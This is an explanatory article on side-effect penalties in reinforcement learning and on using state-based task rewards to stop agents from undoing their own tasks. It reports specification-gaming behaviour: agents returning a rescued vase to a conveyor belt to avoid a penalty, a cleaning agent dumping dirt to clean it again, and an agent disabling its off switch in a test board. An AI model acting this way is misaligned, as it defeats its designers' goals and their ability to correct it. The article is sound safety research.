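# State-based task rewards as a way to remove side-effect incentives

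## How a penalty for side effects can make an agent undo its own task

An impact penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an artificial agent's reward to discourage it from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Under some impact penalties, an agent gets the most reward by completing its task, collecting the task reward and then undoing what it has done, which is called offsetting. AI safety researchers have proposed a state-based task reward as a remedy. The agent receives this reward in every state where the task is complete, whereas it receives an event-based reward only once, when it completes the task. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) briefly describes the remedy. Vika is the forum name of Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher and the first author of much of the work on offsetting. The state-based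 reward removes the gain from undoing the task but leaves other kinds of side effects to the penalty.

### Agents, states and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. At each time step the world is in some state, which is a complete description of the world at that moment, including, for example, the positions of the agent and a vase. The agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number. One complete run is an episode. A policy is a rule that selects an action in every state.

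The usual mathematical model of this setting is the Markov decision process, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states the assumptions behind this model. The world has time steps with a well-defined state at each, the agent can choose its actions freely, and the designer can assign rewards so that completing the task earns the highest total. Side effects are largely a result of how hard it is to satisfy that assumption about rewards.

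A reward at a later step usually counts for less than the same reward now. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The agent's total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, so with γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as the same reward now. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step, so later rewards count for less because the episode may end before they arrive. An optimal policy is one with the highest achievable expected total.

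In this field, an agent has an "incentive" to do something when doing it raises the total score the agent can earn. The term describes which policy scores best, not a motive, and training tends to push the agent towards that policy.

### Task reward and environment reward

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot whose job is to move a box from one side of a room to the other, with a vase of water in the way. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because the straight path is quicker. The designer can subtract reward for a broken vase, but she would have to do the same for shorted sockets, damaged walls and whatever else the room contains, and think of each of them beforehand. Anything missing from the reward has a value of exactly zero, so the optimal policy will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain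 on the task.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the designer's true preferences into a task reward and an environment reward. The task reward specifies what the agent should achieve, and the environment reward specifies how it should treat its surroundings whatever the task. A designer who builds an agent for a particular job has that job in mind, so she can specify the task reward fairly easily. The environment reward covers everything that could go wrong outside the job, and most of it stays unwritten. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) connects the unwritten part with the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI of specifying everything that an action leaves unchanged.

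Shah and colleagues also explain that people have already arranged the places where they live and work to suit themselves. An intact vase stands on a table because somebody wanted it there, and an arbitrary change to the room is more likely to spoil something than improve it. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat a penalty on large changes as a coarse approximation to the environment reward. With this penalty, the reward falls whenever the agent alters a vase, socket or wall, so the designer doesn't need to list them.

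### The penalised reward

With such a penalty, the reward at step t is

R(sₜ) = r(sₜ) − β · d(sₜ, s′ₜ)

Here r is the reward the designer wrote, sₜ is the current state, and s′ₜ is the baseline state the designer compares it with. The deviation measure d expresses the difference between the two states as a number, and β is the weight on that number.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, preferred penalizing irreversible changes to forbidding them, because some tasks require such changes. An agent cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, so a rule against all irreversible acts would forbid the omelette. With a penalty of the right size, an agent carrying a box would walk around a vase rather than break it to save a few steps, but an agent making an omelette would still break the eggs, because the reward for the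 omelette exceeds the penalty.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, meaning the state of the world when the episode began. It fails wherever the world changes by itself. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that this baseline gives an agent an incentive to resist every source of change, including natural processes and the actions of other agents. Shah and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy train that runs along a track. When the agent was penalised for departures from the starting state, it immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays where it is. Such behaviour counts as interference, which Krakovna and colleagues defined in 2020 as a departure from the default course of action for a purpose other than the task. Their standard example is an agent that takes food from a person who is eating it.

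The initial inaction baseline removes those events from the comparison. It is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start of the episode. The person eats the food in that imagined world too, so the agent isn't penalized for its loss. However, using this baseline requires simulating the world without the agent's actions and deciding what counts as doing nothing, which is far from obvious for a robot holding a heavy box.

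Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The baseline updates at each step, so it includes the effects of the agent's earlier actions. It misses some delayed effects but is still used. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it penalizes an action only once and does not penalize inaction.

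In this literature, a baseline is a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard of performance, so it need not be a good state of affairs. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) draws this distinction explicitly. In the conveyor belt example, the initial inaction baseline is a world with a broken vase.

### Measuring the deviation

Unreachability, the simplest of the measures that Krakovna and colleagues compared, is how hard it is to get from the current state to the baseline state. One weakness is that the penalty reaches its maximum once the baseline is unreachable, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a second.

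For each possible state, relative reachability compares how easily the agent could reach it from the baseline with how easily the agent can reach it now, then averages the losses over all states. A room with two vases has four states: both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Breaking the first vase puts two of the four states out of reach, for a penalty of 1/2. Breaking the second as well raises the penalty to 3/4.

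Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility, which measures side effects in terms of goals instead of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random, and the penalty is the total change in how much of each reward the agent could still earn. For example, spilling paint on a factory floor makes every goal that involves a clean floor harder to achieve.

Each measure comes in several versions, and what happens to the vase depends on which one is used. A discounted measure gives a state n steps away a reachability of γⁿ, so a state that the agent can reach only slowly counts as partly lost. In a world without chance events, an undiscounted measure gives 1 to every state that the agent can reach at all and 0 to the rest. A truncated measure penalizes only losses relative to the baseline, while an absolute measure also penalizes gains. The choice between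 these two also affects whether an agent disables its own off switch.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

In an example that Krakovna and colleagues gave in 2018, a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break. The designer rewards the agent for taking the vase off the belt and penalizes differences from the initial inaction baseline. Had the agent done nothing, the vase would have broken, so saving it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays whole. The agent can end the deviation by putting the vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues describe the same problem with a robot that rescues things people have thrown away by mistake. It saves a vase from disposal, collects its reward and then disposes of the vase.

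A hypothetical 20-step episode shows the size of the incentive. The agent lifts the vase at step 3, just before it would break, and receives a one-time reward of 50. It receives a penalty of 1 for each step at which the world differs from the baseline. The vase is broken in the baseline from step 4 onwards, so an agent that holds the vase until the end differs from the baseline for 17 steps and receives a total penalty of 17. If the agent instead puts the vase back and it breaks, so that the world matches the baseline again from step 9, the total penalty is only 5.

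| Policy | Payment | Penalty | Total | Vase at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | Broken |
| Lift the vase and hold it | 50 | 17 | 33 | Intact |
| Lift the vase, then put it back | 50 | 5 | 45 | Broken |

Putting the vase back earns 12 more than holding it, one for each of the 12 steps that no longer carry a penalty. A larger task reward would not change this difference. With a reward of R, holding the vase earns R − 17 and putting it back earns R − 5, so the difference is 12 whatever R is. The agent has its reward by the end of step 3, and nothing it does afterwards can change that.

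Changing the penalty weight does not help either. Let c be the penalty for each differing step. Holding the vase then earns 50 − 17c and putting it back earns 50 − 5c, so putting it back earns more for every c above zero. Once c passes 10, the penalty for even five steps exceeds the reward of 50, and the agent does best to leave the vase on the belt from the start. At c = 0, the agent has no reason to put the vase back, but no reason to keep holding it either, since both policies earn 50. Discounting later steps shrinks the gap between the totals without changing its sign.

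Lindner and colleagues argue that a sensible-looking reward and a sensible-looking penalty can combine badly because of the task's consequences, which are often the reason for doing the task. Here the consequence is an unbroken vase. The designer rewarded the agent for lifting the vase but not for the vase staying whole, so the unbroken vase had a value of zero in the task reward, while the penalty counted it as a change. Vika calls such consequences task effects, and a reward of 1 for each state with an intact vase would give them a value of their own.

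### The Vase experiment

For the 2019 revision of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested whether agents would learn this policy. They used a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves one square at a time, with a vase on a belt. Taking the vase off the belt earned a reward of 50, moving did not reduce the reward, and every episode lasted 20 steps. The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, a method that keeps a table estimating the future reward for each pair of state and action and updates it from experience. The agents acted at random at first. The experimenters lowered the share of random actions to zero over 9,000 episodes, then ran 1,000 more without any. They also supplied a perfect model of what inaction would lead to, so that errors in computing the baseline could not affect the results.

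The score came from a performance function that the agents never observed. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced this kind of function, which represents the designer's true preferences about both the task and how safely the agent does it. Krakovna and colleagues rescaled the score so that 1 is the best possible result and 0 is the result of the unwanted behaviour, and averaged it over 20 runs with different random seeds. For each penalty they tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the highest average performance over the last 100 episodes. This procedure favours the penalties, because a designer outside the laboratory has no hidden score for tuning β, and would have little need for a penalty if she could write one down.

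The agent without a penalty scored 0.98. With the initial inaction baseline, agents penalized using the discounted versions of unreachability and relative reachability scored 0, even at the best of eight penalty weights, as expected from the arithmetic of the illustrative case. Those agents moved the vase off the belt and then put it back on, letting it break. The experimenters designed this board to bring out the behaviour, so the result doesn't show how often offsetting would occur elsewhere. It does show that a simple learner can find the offsetting policy without help.

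Every penalty with the starting-state baseline did well in the vase test, because the vase is whole at the start and keeping it whole keeps the agent close to the baseline. In a companion test, the object on the belt was sushi and the agent's task was to reach a goal square. The starting-state versions of relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, and they scored 0. A comparison with the starting state favours taking the object off the belt in both tests, even though doing so is the task in the first and interference in the second.

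The stepwise baseline also did well with every measure, for a reason that Turner and colleagues had given when they introduced it. The initial inaction baseline penalizes the agent repeatedly for a single rescue, for as long as the vase remains unbroken. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent only when it lifts the vase. One step later, holding the vase is compared with doing nothing while already holding it, which is the same action, so it adds no penalty. With the illustrative penalty of 1 for each departure from inaction, lifting and holding the vase earns 49, and returning it to the belt could only add penalties.

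The initial inaction baseline gave mixed results, and they depended on the version of the deviation measure.

| Deviation measure, with the initial inaction baseline | Outcome in the Vase experiment |
|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Agent puts the vase back |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Agent keeps the vase off the belt |
| Relative reachability, discounted, truncated | Agent puts the vase back |
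| Relative reachability, discounted, absolute | Agent puts the vase back |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, truncated | Agent keeps the vase off the belt |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, absolute | Agent puts the vase back |
| Attainable utility, discounted, truncated | Mixed |
| Attainable utility, discounted, absolute | Agent puts the vase back |

The measures that avoided offsetting are undiscounted and count only losses. When an agent has taken the vase off the belt and the baseline contains a broken vase, the agent can still reach the broken-vase state by putting the vase back and waiting. Every other state reachable from the baseline is also still reachable. The agent can also reach states with a whole vase, which can't be reached from the baseline, but a truncated measure ignores this gain. The penalty for the rescue is zero, so the agent has no incentive to put the vase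 back.

Discounting restores the penalty because the broken-vase state, though still reachable, is some steps away, and distance now counts. Suppose it is 5 steps away and γ is 0.99, the value that Krakovna and colleagues used. Its reachability is then 0.99⁵, or about 0.951, compared with 1 for a world already in that state, so discounted unreachability penalizes the agent by about 0.049 at every step, before multiplication by β. This is small compared with the reward of 50, but the agent keeps that reward whether or not the vase breaks, and the penalty recurs until it does. An absolute measure also restores the penalty, because it counts the newly reachable states with an intact vase as a deviation.

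Discounted attainable utility with truncation sometimes avoided offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues suspected that this happened because the learning had not converged, and did not credit the measure for it. They left undiscounted attainable utility out of the comparison because of similar issues.

This pattern shows that an asymmetric penalty is not enough to stop an agent from undoing its task. In the first version of the paper, in 2018, Krakovna and colleagues attributed the problem to symmetry, because a simple distance between states penalizes an agent as much for preventing an irreversible event as for causing one. They suggested that an asymmetric measure, with a larger penalty for what the agent cannot reverse, could help. Discounted unreachability and discounted, truncated relative reachability are both asymmetric in this way, but both scored 0, because any recurring penalty for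 a saved vase is enough to give the agent an incentive to destroy it.

The undiscounted, truncated measures avoid that penalty, but they also don't penalize any change the agent could still reverse. A household robot that did its job and left all the chairs in the garden would receive no penalty as long as it could carry them back in. Krakovna and colleagues concluded that a designer who wants to penalize reversible changes as well has to use the stepwise baseline. A year later, Krakovna argued for keeping the initial inaction baseline and changing what the designer rewards.

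## Paying for every state in which the task is complete

Krakovna argued for a state-based reward in July 2020 and repeated the argument with colleagues in an appendix that October. An impact penalty ignores the task, so a designer who uses one already relies on the task reward to offset the penalty for changes the task requires, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

An event-based reward compensates the agent only once for the penalty on a rescued vase, but the penalty recurs. A state-based reward compensates the agent at every step where the penalty applies. This difference matters only if the agent keeps acting after it finishes the task. If the episode ended as soon as the agent lifted the vase, no further penalty would follow, and a single reward would be enough.

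### Which effects the agent should undo

Krakovna and colleagues conclude that offsetting is desirable when the effect was only a means to the task and undesirable when the effect is part of the task's objective. An agent that opens the front door on its way to the shop should close it again, because opening the door was only a means of getting there. If the agent's task is to rescue a vase, it should leave the vase safe, because the vase's safety is the objective.

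The penalty cannot reflect this distinction, because it depends only on the current state and the baseline. The stepwise baseline removes every incentive to offset, including the incentive to close the door. Only the task reward contains information about the task, so Krakovna and colleagues propose that the designer draw the distinction there. They accept that a task reward can't cover everything the agent should not do, but they argue that saying which effects belong to the task is part of saying what the agent should do. For example, a designer who asks for a vase to be rescued already knows that she wants it unbroken afterwards.

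Their formal definition of interference fits this division of labour. A penalty encourages interference if, when the task reward is zero in every state, some policy scores higher than doing nothing from the start of the episode. They prove that their own version, an extra reward for keeping future tasks possible, does not encourage interference in deterministic environments. Under a penalty that meets this standard, the agent departs from the default course of events only when the task reward makes it worthwhile. Keeping a vase whole when it would otherwise have broken is such a departure, but once the agent has received an event-based reward, the task reward gives it no further reason to protect the vase. On this view, the agent puts the vase back because the task reward is incomplete, not because the penalty is defective.

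Krakovna said in a 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast, that "preventing bad offsetting is the reward function's job". She had preferred the stepwise baseline in 2019, and she acknowledged that her new proposal requires more work from the designer.

### The vase example with pay for every step

The 20-step example shows how large the reward has to be. The timing and the penalty stay the same, but instead of giving 50 points once, the designer now gives r points for each step at which the vase is intact. The totals below leave out the first three steps because the vase is intact then whatever the agent does.

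An agent that holds the vase until the end gains r and loses 1 at each of 17 steps. An agent that puts the vase back, so that it is broken from step 9 onward, gains r and loses 1 at each of only 5 steps.

| Policy | Total | With r = 3 | With r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lift the vase and hold it | 17(r − 1) | 34 | −8.5 |
| Lift the vase, then put it back | 5(r − 1) | 10 | −2.5 |

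The agent does best to hold the vase when r = 3 and to leave it on the belt when r = 0.5. Holding the vase earns 12(r − 1) more than putting it back, which is positive exactly when r is above 1. Rescuing the vase is also worthwhile only when r is above 1, so no value of r makes it best to rescue the vase and then destroy it. Under the event-based reward, any value above 5 made that the best behavior.

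The condition does not depend on the discount factor or the length of the episode. Each step with a whole vase adds r − 1, and discounting shrinks this amount without changing its sign. In a 200-step episode, holding the vase would earn 197(r − 1).

A payment that is too small also causes a failure the designer can easily notice. With r = 0.5, the agent never lifts the vase, and she will see this in the first trial. With an event-based reward of 50, the agent appears to succeed, and she discovers the problem only if she looks at the vase later.

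The penalty still applies to everything the reward doesn't mention. Suppose the agent has to open a cupboard to make room for the vase, and the open cupboard adds 1 point per step to the penalty from step 4. With r = 3, an agent that leaves the cupboard open until the end earns 17 × (3 − 2) = 17. If it closes the cupboard after two steps, it earns 34 − 2 = 32. The agent therefore does best by keeping the vase and closing the cupboard, even though the designer didn't specify anything about cupboards.

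### How the payment compares with the penalty

Krakovna and colleagues suggest a reward of 1 for each state with an intact vase and 0 otherwise, but they don't give a size for the penalty. Whether 1 is enough depends on the penalty weight β, so the designer has to choose the reward and the weight together. In the earlier example of discounted unreachability, the deviation was about 0.049 per step, so a reward of 1 exceeds the penalty only while β is below about 20. At 300, the largest weight in the 2019 Vase experiment, the penalty would be nearly 15 points per step, and the agent would leave the vase on the belt.

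The match between the two conditions also depends on a constant penalty. If the consequences of a rescue spread, the world may drift further from the baseline and the penalty may grow. Suppose the penalty is 0.25 at the first step after the rescue and rises by 0.25 at every step, while the agent receives a reward of r = 3 per step. At the twelfth step, the penalty equals the reward. An agent that holds the vase for all 17 steps gets a net total of 12.75, but if it could destroy the vase after the twelfth step and return the penalty to zero, it would get 16.5. To prevent this, the reward per step has to exceed the largest penalty the agent will face, which is 4.25 here. In a 200-step episode with the same growth, it would have to exceed 49.25, so the designer would need to know roughly how long the agent will run.

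Krakovna and colleagues argued for the remedy in 2020 but did not test it. Their experiments that year used four kinds of gridworld: a belt carrying sushi, a vase in the agent's path, a box blocking its way, and a set of boxes and coins. In each, the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, such as collecting a coin. None of the tasks was to save something that would otherwise be lost, so their method's good results do not show whether a state-based reward stops an agent from undoing a rescue.

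A direct test could use the 2019 board and replace the single reward of 50 with a reward for every step the vase is whole. The arithmetic predicts that agents with the discounted measures, which scored 0 in 2019, would keep the vase when β is small and leave it on the belt when β is large. The arithmetic doesn't predict how reliably a learning agent would find the best policy.

### Lump sums that depend on the vase staying whole

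A designer could also make a single reward depend on whether the vase stays whole. She could give a reward L at a fixed end point, step 20, if the vase is whole then. Or she could give L when the agent lifts the vase and subtract it if the vase breaks later.

Without discounting, the two schemes give the same totals. An agent that holds the vase gets L − 17. An agent that puts it back gets −5, because it either never receives L or has to return it, and it still takes five steps of penalty. With L = 50, holding the vase gives 33, so the agent keeps holding it. The original reward therefore failed because the agent could keep the reward after the vase broke, not because it was given all at once.

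The same lump sum of 50 is not enough in a longer episode. Over 200 steps, holding the vase incurs a penalty of 197, so the agent ends with −147 and does better by letting the vase break. A lump sum has to exceed the total penalty over the remaining steps, whereas a reward for every step grows with the episode's length at the same rate as a constant penalty.

With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 1 per step, a returnable lump-sum reward given on completion never has to exceed 99 (0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + …), because penalties in the distant future count for little. A lump-sum reward given at a distant end date has to be much larger, because it is discounted too. The table gives the amount that each reward must exceed for holding the vase to be the best policy.

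| Length of episode | Paid at every step | Paid on completion, returnable | Paid at the end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 1 | 15.5 | 18.4 |
| 200 steps | 1 | 85 | 618 |
| 1,000 steps | 1 | 99 | 2.2 million |

A reward at an end date also encourages the agent to delay any task that it can do late. A robot rewarded for a tidy room at six o'clock incurs a penalty from the moment the room becomes tidier than it would have been without the robot, so it does best to start tidying as late as it can, and the room stays untidy all day. This problem doesn't appear in the vase example because nobody can rescue the vase after it has broken. Under the returnable reward, tidying early incurs more penalties but also brings the reward sooner, so the best time depends on the discount factor and the sizes of the reward and the penalty.

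The end-date payment has a practical advantage, since the designer needs to inspect the room only once. To pay for every step, or to take back a payment when the task comes undone, she must be able to tell at any time whether the task is still complete.

### An intact vase or a vase off the belt

Krakovna and colleagues describe the rewarded states either as those where the vase is intact or as those where it is off the belt. The difference hardly matters in their gridworld, because the vase breaks when it reaches the end of the belt, but in other environments the two conditions would reward different behaviour.

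A reward for an intact vase starts at step 1, while the vase is still on the belt, so the agent gains nothing by lifting it early. If the penalty counts the vase's position as well as its condition, the agent loses 2 more points by lifting it at step 1 instead of step 3, because the world differs from the baseline for two more steps. The agent therefore does best to wait until the last moment when a rescue is certain to succeed. This delay does no harm in a world without chance events, but a real gripper might slip. An agent that estimated this risk correctly would start earlier, because it would lose r points at every remaining step if the vase broke, while an agent that underestimated the risk would wait too long.

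If the agent is rewarded for each step the vase is off the belt, the reward starts only once the agent lifts it. Lifting the vase at step 1 instead of step 3 adds two steps of reward and two of penalty, a net gain of 2(r − 1), or 4 points with r = 3, so the agent has a reason to act at once. But it has no reason to keep the vase whole. It could lift the vase at step 3 and immediately drop it on the floor. The vase is then broken from step 4, as it is in the baseline, so the agent gets no penalty if the deviation measure ignores where the pieces lie. It gets 17 × 3 = 51 points, compared with 34 for holding the vase. This brings back the problem that the state-based reward was supposed to solve.

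Taken literally, the condition is met even by a vase that falls off the end of the belt, so an agent that did nothing would also earn 51. The designer could require the vase to be both off the belt and intact. With r = 3, an agent that lifted the vase at step 1 and held it would then earn 19 × 2 = 38. Dropping the vase or returning it to the belt would end the rewards.

"Off the belt" describes the way of saving the vase that the designer had in mind when she wrote the reward. "Intact" describes the result she wants, so an agent also earns the reward if it stops the belt or puts a cushion at the end of it. Whether she would welcome those solutions depends on what else the belt is for. Even with a state-based reward, she may have to choose between stating the result and excluding particular ways of reaching it.

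### The cleaning agent

The advice to reward results instead of actions is much older than the work on side effects. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) consider an agent that vacuums a dirty floor. One plausible measure of its performance is the amount of dirt it removes in an eight-hour shift. In a footnote, they warn that a clever agent could bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and score well. The designer wants to measure how clean the floor is, but Russell and Norvig note that this is harder than weighing the dirt.

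In a later edition of *Intelligent Agents*, the agent no longer needs an outside supply of dirt, because it cleans the floor, dumps the dirt back and cleans it up again. The chapter instead proposes a state-based reward of one point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise. As a general rule, it advises designers to base the measure on what they want in the environment, not on how they think the agent should behave.

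The chapter applies this measure to a world with two squares and a lifetime of 1,000 steps, so an agent can earn at most 2,000 points. The agent sucks up dirt if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. If clean squares stay clean, no other agent has a higher expected score. But once both squares are clean, the agent keeps moving back and forth needlessly, because the measure doesn't penalize movement. With a penalty of one point per move, it would do badly, and a better agent would stop as soon as it knew that both squares were clean. The points for clean squares specify the result, and a separate penalty discourages unnecessary moves, much as in Krakovna's division of labour.

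With points per step, an agent can still earn the same total in different ways. For example, a floor can be equally clean on average whether the agent does a mediocre job all day or cleans energetically and then takes long breaks. If the owner needs the floor to be spotless at noon, she has to include that in the reward too.

### Repeating a task and undoing it

The cleaning agent dumps its dirt so that it can clean it up and collect the reward again, which increases its total reward even without an impact penalty. This differs from offsetting, in which an agent returns a vase to the belt only to escape the penalty and needs to do so only once.

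Krakovna saw both kinds of behaviour on the same board. On AXRP she recalled that in the board's first version, the agent kept putting the vase on the belt and taking it off again. She changed the board so that the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back on the belt. She called this "a bit of a hack" and said that in a more realistic environment the agent could probably repeat the cycle. The 2019 experiment therefore tested offsetting on a board where she had already prevented repetition by hand.

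The distinction affects the choice of remedy because the stepwise baseline removes the incentive for offsetting but not for repetition. In the 20-step example with that baseline, the agent gains 49 from each rescue and loses 1 each time it returns the vase to the belt, so it would gain 48 per cycle if it could catch the vase again. A reward for every step with an intact vase removes both incentives, provided that the reward exceeds the penalty. An agent that moves the vase on and off the belt then earns no more than one that holds it, because the reward depends only on whether the vase is intact.

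### Rewards that make cycles worthless

Repetition is also a problem in reward shaping, the practice of giving agents extra rewards to speed up learning. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* and reduces the problem to a few states in a row. The agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds 3 points for each move towards it. Moving forward and then back therefore earns 2 − 1 = 1 point. Without discounting, an agent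 that repeats this for long enough earns more than one that goes to the goal.

The solution came from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example the potentials along the row are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and there is no discounting. A move forward still earns 3 extra points, but a move back now loses 3. The agent therefore loses 2 points in total by going forward and back, as it did before the designer added any extra points.

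The formula has the same effect on cycles of any length. When the extra rewards along a path of T steps are discounted and added up, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

where s₀ is the first state on the path and s_T the last. The route between them makes no difference. The factor γ in the formula is needed because the second half of a cycle comes later and so counts for less. Suppose the agent moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 100 and back again, with γ = 0.99. The first move earns 99. The second loses 100, but it comes one step later and therefore counts as 99, so the cycle adds nothing.

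Klassen's slides also give the proof that the extra reward never changes which policy is best. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts optimally. Adding F lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action is still the best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any other kind of change to the reward, except positive linear rescaling, may lead to worse policies unless the designer can assume more about the environment.

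The returnable payment for the vase is closely related to a potential-based reward. Without discounting, a potential of L for a completed task adds L when the agent completes the task and subtracts L when the agent undoes it. The two rewards differ at the end of the episode, when the theorem requires the potential to return to zero. The agent then loses L even if the task is still complete, whereas it would keep a returnable payment. Keeping L is the agent's reason to do the task, so without discounting a returnable payment has the same effect as an end-date payment.

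Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy, so it cannot remove the incentive to offset. In the original example, with 50 points paid once, holding the vase earned 33 and putting it back earned 45. Suppose the designer adds a potential of 100 for every state with an intact vase. The vase is intact at the start, so the agent loses 100 either when the vase breaks or, if it never breaks, when the episode ends. Holding the vase now earns −67 and putting it back earns −55, so the agent still gains 12 points by destroying the vase. A payment of r for every step with an intact vase has no matching deduction at the end, so it can change which policy is best.

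## Changing the comparison point and leaving the reward alone

A state-based reward requires extra work from the designer. The main alternative keeps her reward unchanged and switches the baseline from initial inaction to stepwise inaction, so that the penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that moment.

### The case for the stepwise baseline

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for a change only once, so it gains nothing by undoing the change. A one-time reward can also outweigh a one-time penalty however long the episode lasts. In the vase example, the single reward of 50 would still be enough if the episode lasted 20,000 steps.

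The stepwise baseline also works better when people respond to what the agent has done. Suppose a robot bakes bread and people come to eat it. If the robot had done nothing since the morning, there would be no bread and nobody in the kitchen. Under the initial inaction baseline, the visitors therefore add to the penalty, and the robot can reduce it by keeping them out. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot has no reason to stop them, because once the bread is baked they would come even if it did nothing next.

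Turner and colleagues, who had such responses in mind, treat each baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to be in good order. A designer who uses the starting state as the baseline assumes that the world was in good order when the agent arrived. If she uses initial inaction, she assumes that processes already under way will put the world in order. If she uses stepwise inaction, she assumes that those processes keep adjusting to what the agent does. In *Attainable Utility Preservation*, a later post about the experiments, Turner wrote that the stepwise baseline is probably the correct one for near-term agents.

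### Five small boards

Turner and colleagues tested the baselines on five gridworlds, each built around one kind of mistake. In Options, the agent can permanently wedge a crate into a corner. In Damage, it can bump into a person, and in Correction, it can disable its own off switch. In Interference, it can block a pallet headed to a person. In Offset, it can rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back.

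The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square or, in Offset, for rescuing the vase. If it made the mistake, the experimenters subtracted 2 from its score, which it never saw. In Offset, an agent that kept the vase safe scored 1, one that did nothing scored 0, and one that rescued the vase and put it back scored −1. The penalty measured changes in attainable utility, using 30 randomly generated auxiliary rewards. Most agents had a perfect model of the board and planned nine steps ahead.

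| Penalty | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility, initial inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, without a model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
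| Relative reachability, initial inaction | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The two attainable-utility agents that used initial inaction and stepwise inaction with a model differed only in their baseline. Only one put the vase back, so the baseline accounts for the difference. The Vase experiment by Krakovna and colleagues supports the same conclusion.

However, an agent with no penalty also passed Offset, so a pass there means only that the penalty did not add a bad incentive. The boards also did not cover the main objection to the stepwise baseline, because none of them contained a harmful delayed effect that the agent had to start in order to complete the task and could still prevent.

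### The SafeLife study

The gridworlds had a few dozen states each. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread far. The agent sees a window of 25 by 25 cells, and it can move, create or destroy a neighbouring cell, or do nothing. Depending on the task, it earns reward for building grey patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells. The level also contains green patterns, which do not affect the reward but which the agent should leave alone.

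The world was too large for the researchers to give every state its own random reward. They let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number, which they used as the only auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how much of that reward it could earn after each action, and 3.9 million steps learning the task while the penalty weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1. Two of the four tasks used longer or modified schedules. The researchers also trained a comparison agent with the same learning algorithm, PPO, but no penalty. They generally averaged results over four sets of eight levels, with five random seeds for each set.

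| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | Reward, compared with the unpenalized agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |

With a cruder penalty on any cell that differed from its starting value, the agent disturbed fewer green cells than with the stepwise penalty in two of the tasks where only the agent changed the world. Where new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. The starting-state baseline thus failed in a large world for much the same reason as in the small ones.

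These results show that a stepwise penalty can work without a model of the environment and without much loss of reward. They don't show that it works better than a penalty based on initial inaction, which the study didn't test, and no task tested for offsetting. The researchers trained the agent with a stepwise comparison but measured side effects against initial inaction, comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been had the level evolved without the agent.

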